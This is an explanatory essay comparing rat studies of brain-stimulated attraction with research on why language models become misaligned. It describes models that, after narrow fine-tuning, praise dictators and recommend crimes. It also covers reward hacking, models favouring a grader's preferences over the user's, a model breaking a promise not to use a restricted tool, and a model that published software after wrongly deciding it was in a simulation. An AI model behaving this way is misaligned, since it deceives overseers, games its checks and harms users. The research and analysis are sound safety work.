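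Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with more rats and found stronger results. They stimulated neurons of all types in the central amygdala in 26 rats, and only neurons with D1 dopamine receptors in another 19. Over the first three days, the first group took an average of 13.9 shocks per session and the second took 14.5, compared with 1.8 for controls. The researchers limited each session to 20 shocks to prevent unnecessary suffering, and some rats would probably have taken more without the limit. Stimulating two other types of neuron, one with D2 receptors and one that releases a stress-related chemical, produced no attraction.

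Nguyen and Berridge also put a cardboard barrier across the chamber that rats had to climb over to reach the rod. Stimulated rats crossed it and took a shock 10 to 12 times per session on average, compared with 1.4 times for controls. The laser came on only near the rod, so it was off while a rat was behind the barrier. The rats were therefore drawn, at least briefly, to something they could not see while they were not being stimulated. Lhermitte's patients used whatever was put in front of them, which did not require attraction to something out of sight.

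### New attraction or lost fear

The evidence suggests that the rats did not put up with the shocks just to get the laser. Warlow and colleagues let rats turn on the laser without the rod, by touching a metal spout, and only 7 of 29 did so reliably. Most of Nguyen and Berridge's rats did work for the laser, but those that did not still took about 14 shocks per session from the rod. A rat that wanted only the laser could also have hovered near the rod without touching it, but none did.

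Pain relief seems unlikely to explain the rats' attraction to the shock rod, although the amygdala helps regulate pain. A painless rod did not attract them, and their flinching suggests that the shocks still hurt. Warlow and colleagues also gave some rats a tone followed by a shock they could not escape. When the laser came on with the tone, the rats froze for longer, whereas pain relief should have made them freeze for less time.

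Disinhibition is harder to dismiss. Nguyen and Berridge tested a harmless rod that looked like the electrified one, and their average numbers of touches show how much an ordinary rat explores a rod that does not hurt:

| Rats | Electrified rod, laser on | Harmless rod, laser on | Harmless rod, laser off |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neuron types stimulated | 13.9 | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| D1 neurons stimulated | 14.5 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
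| Controls | 1.8 | 25.8 | 24.0 |

Control rats touched the harmless rod about 25 times and the electrified one fewer than twice, so the shocks had nearly eliminated their ordinary curiosity. The stimulated rats touched the electrified rod almost as often as the harmless one. From these numbers alone, one could conclude that the laser had removed the stimulated rats' fear and released a curiosity that all rats have.

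I think lost fear is part of the explanation but not all of it. If the laser had only removed fear, the rats should have treated the two rods alike. Warlow and colleagues' rats spent an average of 81 seconds chewing the electrified rod on the third day, but they never chewed the harmless one. They also made more than three times as many nose-pokes to hear a sound that had accompanied the electrified rod as to hear a sound from their home cage. Nguyen and Berridge found a weaker effect. Their rats poked more on the day when they could earn the rod's sound, but half the pokes went into a hole that did nothing. Lost fear also can't explain why the laser made rats ignore sugar for cocaine, because there was no fear to remove.

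### What the rats learned

When Nguyen and Berridge switched off the laser on the fourth day, the average number of shocks fell to 3.0 in one group and 2.1 in the other. When they switched it back on the next day, the averages rose to 11.2 and 11.5. In the earlier study, all the rats approached the rod at least once on the day without the laser, but they almost stopped chewing it after the first shock and began kicking bedding at it. They had evidently learned that it hurt, but the stimulation had kept them from avoiding it.

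Learning alone therefore did not sustain the attraction; the stimulation had to continue. But the rats also had to learn which object came with stimulation, because they could not have known from the laser alone where to go when a barrier hid the rod, or which sound to work for. So a learned attraction can vanish almost as soon as stimulation stops, which makes Mr. B.'s immediate return to his old records weaker evidence against learning than it first seems.

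Pairing the laser with the harmless rod or a wooden block did not make rats want either object. Warlow and colleagues suggest that an object must already provoke a strong reaction, pleasant or unpleasant, before stimulation can make it a target. The electrified rod's pull therefore went from negative to positive, rather than rising from 0 as a new target's would in the simplest version of the model. Still, nothing suggests that the rats were attracted to electrified rods beforehand, and unlike the salt-starved rats, they had no known appetite that shocks could satisfy. This makes the electrified rod the best experimental evidence that a brain change can create a new target.

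### A capacity without an object

After these rats had pursued the rod, Warlow and colleagues found high activity in the rats' nucleus accumbens and in the midbrain area that supplies it with dopamine, much as in rats that had pursued sugar or cocaine. The rats had not acquired a new motivational system. The ability to become attached to something painful may even be normal early in life. Nguyen and Berridge cite a study in which rat pups less than ten days old came to prefer a smell that had accompanied shocks, though by day 21 pups always avoided it.

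It makes more sense to say that the rats had a general capacity to want things intensely, and that the pairing determined what they wanted, than to say that they had a latent desire for the rod that the laser brought out. On the second account, every rat would also have had a latent desire for whatever else the experimenters might have chosen. A rat in the first experiment would have had both a latent devotion to sugar that excluded cocaine and a latent devotion to cocaine that excluded sugar.

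That capacity is a susceptibility, and some susceptibilities limit what an animal can come to want more than others. Sodium hunger limits it to salt and cues that predict salt. A rat's inherited ability to hunt directs it toward small animals. Stimulation of the central amygdala allows a much wider range of objects, since rats came to want sugar, cocaine and even a painful rod, but it still excludes objects that leave the rat indifferent. Knowing that an animal has such a susceptibility may therefore let us predict a great deal or almost nothing about what it will come to want.

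### From rats to people

A rat's attraction to a rod is very different from a person's values. People can disapprove of what they want, and some of their commitments depend on ideas, as the bus conductor's faith did. The experiments are more relevant to urges, such as a gambler's pull toward a slot machine. Berridge took part in both rod studies, so a replication by an unconnected laboratory would be useful.

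People sometimes seek out pain without brain stimulation. Nguyen and Berridge describe an experiment in which volunteers tried an electric shock and said they would pay to avoid another. The researchers then left them alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do except press a button that gave the shock. Several pressed it once or twice, perhaps from boredom or curiosity, but one took 190 shocks, which those motives are unlikely to explain.

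*Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity*, a 2026 review, applies the idea of wanting to human impulsivity. It proposes that negative emotion makes the dopamine system respond more strongly to signs of reward, so people pursue rewards more vigorously. If this is right, distress can amplify wanting in people without necessarily giving them anything new to want.

The timing of the stimulation also differs from most clinical cases. The laser came on only when a rat was near one object, while a tumor or a daily drug affects the brain whatever the person is doing. Such a constant influence would probably change many desires at once, unless something else in the person's life singled out one object. Seizures are brief, like the laser stimulation, but most are unpredictable, so they would rarely coincide with the same object often enough to make it attractive.

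## A language model trained on insecure code

Researchers can control a language model even more closely than they can control a laboratory rat. They can copy the model, train each copy on different material, and read or change any number inside it as it writes. In 2025 they found that a little extra training on insecure computer code could make a chatbot praise dictators and recommend crimes. Since then they have debated whether the training brought out something the model already contained.

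### How a chatbot gets its character

Pre-training, the first stage of training, teaches a language model to predict how a text continues. Much of what people write is about people, so a model predicts better if it keeps track of what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this. A persona is a character, with its own traits and aims, that a model has learned to represent and enact.

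Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data or rewards. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. They give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its internal numbers until the Assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and safe. Marks and colleagues think that the model is still something like an author after this training, and that the Assistant is the character it usually writes. Developers can fine-tune the chatbot again on other material.

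It is unclear whether a language model has motives. Marks and colleagues think it can be a mistake to attribute goals to the model, but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do to David. They leave open whether the model also has aims outside its personas. On their view, a motive would be the Assistant's tendency to favor some outcome across many conversations. Most of the experiments record only what the Assistant says in single replies, which is weaker evidence of a motive than a rat climbing over a barrier to reach a rod. The researchers do not compare fine-tuning with a tumor or an electrode, so any such parallel goes beyond their claims.

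### The experiment with insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with replies that contained insecure code. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model gave harmful or malicious answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

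A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fitted human values and on coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 on values and at least 50 on coherence, so confused rambling did not count. Many of the questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, invited bad answers, so even the 6 percent figure does not estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

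Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Training on secure code did not produce it, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The two groups trained on insecure code had learned to write nearly identical code, but for different apparent reasons, so the code alone could not explain why only one group turned malicious.

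Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with training data other than code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, and each dataset made it broadly misaligned. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

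### Training as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues explain these results with their persona selection model, in which training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the replies in the training data. A helpful, competent programmer rarely slips a security hole into someone's code, but a malicious or sarcastic one might. Training on such replies therefore makes the Assistant more like the malicious or sarcastic character, who also behaves badly on other subjects. If the user has asked for insecure code, a helpful programmer would write it too, so the reply is only weak evidence about the Assistant's character.

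Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a model starts with a 99 percent chance that the Assistant is helpful and a 1 percent chance that it is malicious. A helpful character inserts a security hole 1 percent of the time, and a malicious one 50 percent of the time. After one insecure reply, the chance that the Assistant is malicious becomes

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

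After two examples, the chance is about 96 percent. If the user requests insecure code for a class and both characters would supply it 90 percent of the time, the chance stays at 1 percent however many examples the model sees. Actual fine-tuning shifts the model much less completely than this calculation predicts. Even after 6,000 examples, most of the answers from Betley's model did not count as misaligned. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence does not support a strict version of the idea, in which fine-tuning only updates such probabilities.

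The account also leads to predictions unrelated to harm. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Nobody had trained the model to hold back that number, so release from restraint is a poor explanation. The training seems to have placed the Assistant in that period and given it beliefs from the time.

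If the starting chance of a character is 0, no amount of evidence can raise it, just as no increase in drive can make a person pursue an object whose pull is 0. Selection therefore works only if the model can already represent the character. But a model can represent a motive without having it, as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

### A "toxic persona" inside the model

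Researchers have looked inside models for the characters that this account requires. A model represents each word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. The model Nadaf studied has 48 layers, and each list has 5,120 numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in such a list. Researchers can add a direction to the activations to see whether the model's behavior changes, which they call steering. They can also remove a direction.

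A persona vector is one such direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers record a model's average activations when it is instructed to be evil, then subtract its average activations when it is instructed to be harmless. If the activations were a list of only two numbers and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the vector would be (4, 0). Adding it would raise the first number but not the second. Removing that direction from (5, 2) would set the first number to zero, leaving (0, 2).

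Chen's group found vectors for evil, flattery and making things up, and adding a vector produced the corresponding behavior. Marks and colleagues point out that instructions and fine-tuning shift a model along the same vectors, which they take as a sign that fine-tuning selects a character much as an instruction does.

Wang and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations as the model processed pre-training text, and obtained 2.1 million features. They then picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in misaligned models and steered the original GPT-4o with each in turn. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona," responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the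 original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

Wang and colleagues chose features for their power to cause misalignment, so we should expect those features to cause it. Their responses to ordinary text are more informative: several of the ten strongest respond to sarcasm or satire, so fine-tuning on absurdly bad advice may partly make the Assistant act like a joker. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models and matched them to web texts about villains and domination. Randomly chosen features almost never had the same effect, so steering does not cause misalignment just by disturbing the model.

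*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared training on wrong advice with training on replies written in an evil character. The effects of the evil-character training spread to other subjects much more strongly. This fits persona selection but only weakly supports it, because training on openly malicious replies should make a model more malicious on almost any account.

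### Nadaf's interventions

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after harmful training. Nadaf located the relevant directions before any harmful training, in a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The model processed the same reply twice, once after text describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after text describing the speaker as careful. Since the reply was identical, any difference in the activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf did this in four subject areas, including code and sports, and combined the main differences into a subspace, a small set of directions. The directions from different areas overlapped about 657 times as much as random subspaces would.

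Nadaf then tried removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and adding it to a model that had never received the harmful training.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful training, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Harmful training, random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| Harmful training, persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| No harmful training, persona subspace added | up to 45.4%, rising with strength |

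The first three rows are strong evidence that harmful training normally works through something the model already had. The last row is less informative because Nadaf obtained the subspace by describing a speaker as reckless, so adding it is a little like giving the model that description again. The result shows that the model could play a reckless character, but not that the Assistant was inclined to be one.

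Removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behavior that the training was meant to teach. The model normally followed the bad advice in its training subject about 90 percent of the time, but it never did without the subspace. Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, or even characters in general. Kevin's recovery was similarly hard to interpret because his medication eliminated his libido altogether.

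Timing also mattered. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after harmful training, misalignment fell by about a third. The model might have had other ways to produce the same behavior by then, or removal might work less well after training.

Nadaf measured only one model, but cites another team that removed a persona direction while training two other sizes of Qwen2.5 and also saw misalignment fall. The starting model had already been fine-tuned as a chatbot, which might have created or sharpened the subspace. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not test Nadaf's subspace, but they provide some evidence for an earlier origin. In a different model, they could extract an evil persona vector within the first 0.22 percent of pre-training, and early vectors could still steer the finished chatbot.

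Nadaf also compared training on insecure code with training on educational code. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly more toward misaligned answers than the first step on educational code did. After full training, however, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and educational code 4.5 to 8.0 percent. Persona selection explains well why insecure code would cause more misalignment, but this model's answers did not show that pattern. Misalignment was weak in both groups, so a real difference might have been hard to detect, but the observed difference was in the opposite direction.

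### Forgetting safety training

As of November 2026, researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). One explanation closely resembles Jackson's doctrine of release. Pre-training exposes a model to plenty of cruelty and crime, and safety training teaches it to avoid reproducing them. If further fine-tuning overwrites the safety training, the older behavior may return. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) discusses this possibility and cites another group that describes emergent misalignment as the "release" of harmful capabilities stored in the model.

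If a model became misaligned only by forgetting its safety training, it should behave much as it did before that training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared the two versions question by question. The models' average harmlessness scores usually differed, and the correlation between their scores was only about 0.3, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation between questions. The comparison is rough because a model fresh from pre-training has not learned to answer as a chatbot and may do badly for reasons other than a lack of safety training.

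Wang and colleagues ran a better test with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request without teaching it to refuse harmful ones. If safety training had been holding back a malicious Assistant, this version should already have been malicious. It scored 7 percent for misalignment because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly malicious. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning must therefore have done more than erase safety training, since this version had little of it to erase.

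The educational control is also hard to reconcile with the forgetting account. Learning to write the same insecure code should overwrite roughly as much safety training whether or not the user asked for insecure code. But forgetting may still contribute, because even harmless fine-tuning can evidently weaken some good behavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on highly rated answers from a chemistry forum, and this caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the worst-rated answers did.

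In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, by rewarding bad advice instead of showing examples of it. Restraint also mattered here, as helpful-only versions became considerably more misaligned than safety-trained ones. Weak restraint and a stronger pull may have combined, as two changes may have combined in the pediatrician. Some of the misaligned models also wrote about playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona," which forgetting alone would not explain.

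Misaligned models are easy to correct, at least on the surface. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, about 120 examples of secure code returned a misaligned GPT-4o almost to normal. That recovery does not show whether the training restored restraint or removed the motive, and the same uncertainty arises when a patient's behavior ends after surgery. Other researchers have found that such repairs can leave models misaligned on prompts that resemble the original harmful data. Such a model has something much like a latent motive, and in this case we know that training put it there.

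### Blurred characters and nearby questions

Two other accounts resemble loss of selectivity. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to fill in a moral questionnaire as each of 100 different people, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme possible rating 73 percent of the time, up from 19 percent before. Across four families of models, answers for the same character also became much less consistent. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable.

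If the boundary between a helpful character and a malicious one blurs, the Assistant may take on some of the malice despite having had none before. This is a little like the brain damage that makes a monkey treat a stone as food. But blurring does not explain why the result is so often malicious. Most of the characters a model can play are presumably ordinary people, so mixing them should produce something bland or erratic more often than something cruel.

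The control group gives another reason to doubt that collapse alone explains the misalignment. Training on secure code reduced the consistency of answers by 60 percent on average, compared with 75 percent for insecure code. Secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48 percent, yet that model remained as well aligned as before. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning in general and does not by itself cause misalignment. Costa and Vicente present collapse as an addition to persona selection, and this evidence seems to support no more than that.

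Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads by similarity. For each of hundreds of prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its activations on the harmful training data. After training, the model tended to give more malicious answers to prompts closer to that data. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean malice always fell as distance grew. The same content produced roughly half as much misalignment when the researchers presented it as code instead of advice.

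This looks like loss of selectivity, because the harmful behavior spreads from the training subject to its neighbors and weakens with distance. Li and colleagues contrast it with instructing a model to be evil, where malice was on average almost unrelated to distance. But their four models differed widely, and in one of them malice fell with distance about as steeply under an evil instruction as after harmful training.

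Their results are harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. In one model, the internal directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, but neither resembled the direction for insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its share of misaligned answers from about 4 to 15 percent. Nadaf found that three harmful datasets moved a model in nearly the same direction, but all three consisted of advice rather than code.

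Persona selection can accommodate much of this if fine-tuning selects different characters for different settings. Bad medical advice may be good evidence of how the Assistant behaves as an adviser but weak evidence of how it behaves as a translator. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful suggestions. But if every dataset and setting can have its own character, the account predicts much less unless there is a way to tell in advance which character a dataset will select.

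*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes another explanation for why the change is broad. A general tendency to misbehave may fit the training data more easily and more stably than a rule to misbehave only in code. Fine-tuning would then be likely to produce the general tendency first. This is compatible with persona selection, since adopting a villainous persona the model already has is a simple way to produce many kinds of bad reply.

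### Answers the model does not believe

Training on wrong arithmetic can have the same effect as training on harmful advice, even though wrong arithmetic has nothing in common with a wish to harm people. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a model on mathematics answers at five levels of wrongness. The share of its answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned was 4 percent with the mildest errors and more than 60 percent with the most absurd ones. The trained model wrote wrong answers, but in multiple-choice questions it still gave the true answers a higher probability. The researchers suggest that this conflict between what the model asserts and what it represents as true causes the misalignment.

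They tested the idea by training a model on false versions of 12 facts, with two datasets for each fact. For one, they instructed a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false fact was true. The second method made the model believe the false fact more deeply, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Neither dataset contained openly harmful material, and screening the data with persona vectors did not reveal which would cause more misalignment.

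Of the four readings, a new target fits this account best, because the training creates a new conflict and the Assistant's behavior gets worse as that conflict grows. Wrong arithmetic involves nothing like an attraction that could spread to harming people. But a character who keeps saying what it knows to be false is a liar, and persona selection predicts that training on that character's replies would make the Assistant more dishonest in general. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that dishonesty was among the traits that increased most. If persona selection is the explanation, the motive is new to the Assistant, but it comes from a character the model had already learned.

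An experiment could separate the two explanations by having users openly ask for wrong answers, perhaps as part of a game. If misalignment comes from the conflict between what the model asserts and what it represents as true, the Assistant should still turn bad, because that conflict remains. If the model is selecting a character, the Assistant should change little, because an honest person can give wrong answers in a game.

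## What later training adds to a language model

A patient's life before the illness is usually the best evidence of whether a motive is new. A chatbot's closest equivalent is its pre-training. Researchers can search the kind of text used in pre-training for the origins of a behavior. They can also repeat the pre-training with different text, something doctors can't do with a patient's earlier life.

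### Different stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pre-trained four small language models and varied only the material about AI. One model had ordinary web text. For another, the team filtered out most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two had ordinary text plus synthetic articles, papers and stories, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them harmful. The harmful option would, for example, help an AI avoid shutdown or gain resources.

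| Pre-training text | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic text | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the harmful option half the time, so the ordinary model had no clear inclination to do harm, and the extra stories about bad AI barely changed that. The stories about good AI had a much larger effect, even in scenarios they did not cover. Pre-training can therefore give the Assistant tendencies before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

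These tendencies partly survived later training. The team gave all four models the same chatbot training and an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model then made the harmful choice 34 percent of the time, and the model with good examples 9 percent. The model with extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, which would be surprising if chatbot training merely covered up bad inclinations. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure may make bad behavior easier to train away. But bad examples added only late in pre-training could leave a lasting increase in harmful choices.

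Good examples at the end of pre-training can work almost as well as good examples throughout. When they appeared in only the final 1 percent of the text, the finished assistant made harmful choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when they appeared throughout. These figures come from one training run per condition and measure hypothetical choices, since the models were too small to carry out realistic tasks.

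The better-behaved models were no more resistant to emergent misalignment. If harmful fine-tuning released a bad inclination that the Assistant already had, a model with less of that inclination should have been harder to corrupt. The result is therefore evidence against a latent motive in the Assistant, but much weaker evidence against persona selection. In the invented case used earlier, the Assistant has a 1 percent chance of being malicious, and two insecure replies raise it to about 96 percent. If better pre-training cuts the starting chance to 0.1 percent, two replies raise it to 71 percent and three to 99 percent. One extra example more than offsets the tenfold reduction in the starting chance, and harmful fine-tuning uses thousands of examples.

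### Villains on the web

Vetter and colleagues matched persona features in the misaligned model to human-written web pages about villains and domination, then tested whether such pages could cause the misalignment. They used pages from a public collection because the developers of the four models keep their pre-training text secret.

For three of the features, the researchers turned the human-written pages into training examples. A language model wrote a question that each page might answer, and another tidied the page without changing its content or tone. In a separate dataset, a model used each page only as a theme and wrote a new question and answer. The results for Google's Gemma 3 show the difference:

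| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written answers on the same themes | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Harmful medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |

Training on the human-written pages mostly made the model incoherent. After training on model-written answers based on randomly chosen pages, the model gave misaligned answers 4.0 percent of the time, so the villainous themes mattered as well as the format.

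Fine-tuning on the unedited pages strengthened 21 of the 23 matching features tested, but the Assistant did not become reliably villainous. On a simple latent reading, the Assistant already contains a villain, so strengthening the villain should have brought it out. Perhaps the features did not grow strong enough, since adding one directly to Gemma 3 raised its misaligned answers to 62 percent. Vetter and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning "binds" a persona from pre-training to the assistant role. The model can learn more about villains from a page about one, but a cruel reply to a user is evidence that the Assistant itself is a villain. In that case, the character comes from pre-training, and the Assistant adopts its aims during fine-tuning.

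Another of Nadaf's results fits this interpretation. Removing the persona subspace from a model's activations during harmful training prevented misalignment. Removing it from the training updates to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, made no difference, and 26.6 percent of answers were still misaligned. Apparently, the training only had to make the model use those directions when the Assistant was speaking, and did not have to add anything new to them.

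However, the human-written pages may have failed because web pages do not look like replies to a user. Models trained on the unedited pages often produced more web pages. Model-written text might also carry some other signal that makes misalignment more likely. Training a model on cruel replies that people wrote to real questions would help separate these possibilities.

### Aims that training installs

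Training can create goal-directed behavior in a network that has learned nothing yet. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random numbers have reached superhuman skill at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of showing examples. These networks had no human games to copy and no initial tendency to play toward a win.

It is harder to say what such a system has learned to pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn to seek an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, or two different objects one after the other. An agent that always heads for a red triangle might be seeking red things or triangles, and which one is unclear until it encounters a red square. In a well-known earlier case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin always placed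 at the right-hand end of a level, and the agent learned to run to the right. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that training constrains a model's actions more tightly than its motives.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a language model follows the preferences of its user or of its grader, the system that scores its work. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, fine-tunes two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents say that the grader prefers one style of code and the user prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If a style is used 80 percent of the time by the copy whose documents say the grader prefers it, and 30 percent of the time by the copy whose documents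 say the user does, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed neither preference would have a gap near zero.

To check the test, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favored the authority it was trained to please. The choice of authority was as arbitrary as the choice between sugar and cocaine in Warlow and colleagues' experiment with rats.

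The aim of pleasing someone was probably not new in these models, but its object was. Pre-training text is full of people who want approval from a boss, a parent or a king. In the discussion below *RL creates split personas*, one of the researchers doubts that "persona" is the right word and remarks that no "type of guy" lives for the approval of OpenAI's leadership. That is true of a type that narrow, but courtiers are familiar characters. Whether the motive counts as new depends on how broadly one describes its object, as with the patient who falls in love with one singer. Pre-training would explain the readiness to flatter, while only the later training explains why one model flatters OpenAI's leadership and another flatters the user.

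### Learning to cheat

Developers sometimes add an aim without meaning to. A model rewarded for passing a test may find a way to fool the test, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat this way could make a model misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicates the effect, with four or five training runs per condition.

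The same study found that the damage was smaller with inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions make the undesired behavior acceptable. Similarly, training on insecure code did not harm the Assistant's character when the code was for a computer security course. Whether cheating spreads to other harm therefore seems to depend on what kind of character would cheat under those instructions. Pre-training text already contains many characters who cheat, so the broader bad behavior need not be a new aim.

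Another result in *Shallow Beliefs* fits less well. The researchers used synthetic documents to give the model a belief that was supposed to protect it in the same way. Behavioral tests suggested that the model had acquired the belief, but learning to cheat still increased its misalignment. If fine-tuning selects a character according to what the behavior implies, the belief should have changed what cheating implied. Perhaps the belief was too shallow to affect learning, as the title suggests.

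Training a model on cheating can also give it a narrower aim. According to a comment on *RL creates split personas*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had trained Claude Opus 4.8 on a wide range of reward hacks and found that the model became strongly reward-seeking without becoming broadly misaligned. A pull toward reward that leaves the rest of the Assistant's character largely unchanged explains this result better than a villainous character does, and it looks more like a new target.

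Højmark and colleagues found that such a pull grew during reinforcement learning. They tested several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve performance and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to rise from the early versions to the late ones, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Learning to cheat also raised the grader gap in another model, from 33 to 86 points on one coding style, though a different model changed far less.

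The researchers had just taught the model which style the grader liked. The model was drawn to the style only because of its beliefs about the grader, much as rats in need of sodium became attracted to a lever that meant salt. Its attraction to what the grader rewarded could also override honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish the job. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether the model kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

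This is good evidence that later training strengthened the grader's influence, but not that it created that influence. All the tested versions came from partway through the run. If an early version already favored the grader slightly, a general increase in eagerness to please would have widened that lead, because multiplying two unequal influences also multiplies the difference between them. Running the same test on the model before any reinforcement learning would help show whether the preference was already there. It would not show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because the researchers' definition does not distinguish between the two.

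Jan Betley offers another explanation in *RL creates split personas*, an August 2026 essay without new experiments. When a model earns reward by cheating on difficult programming tasks, it learns a general lesson, that cheating is acceptable, and a conditional one, that cheating is acceptable in tasks like these. Training on other tasks cancels much of the general lesson but leaves the conditional one. The model ends up with different personas for different settings, rather than one that always tries to please the grader. Betley does not know which explanation is right and thinks each may describe a different kind of misalignment.

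There is evidence that a model's character can depend on its setting. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Betley's colleague Owain Evans, describes a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the question had nothing to do with food. A developer who tested it without mentioning the sea would have found no sign of the misalignment.

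Training might also change what a model believes rather than what it wants. In one incident that Betley discusses, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a piece of software would be an unacceptable attack if it were on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and published it. If reinforcement learning rewards models for treating every difficult task as a simulation, a model could do harm without any new wish to. It would still have its restraint, but would not apply it in what it believed was a simulation.

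### Agency outside any persona

Each of these aims could belong to a character the model plays. Anthropic, in its summary of the persona selection model, calls it an open question whether later training also gives an AI goals and agency independent of its simulated personas.

Marks and colleagues describe two opposed pictures of a language model. In one, the model is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has alien goals of its own, plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them, and could always overrule it. In the other, the model is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own, so someone who fully understood the Assistant would understand everything the chatbot is trying to do.

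On an intermediate view, a new aim could arise without a monster. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users in conversation, and the model learns to switch to whichever character a particular user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue longer conversations, even if none of the characters wanted them. That aim would have come from the later training, so looking for a character with the same aim in pre-training would turn up nothing.

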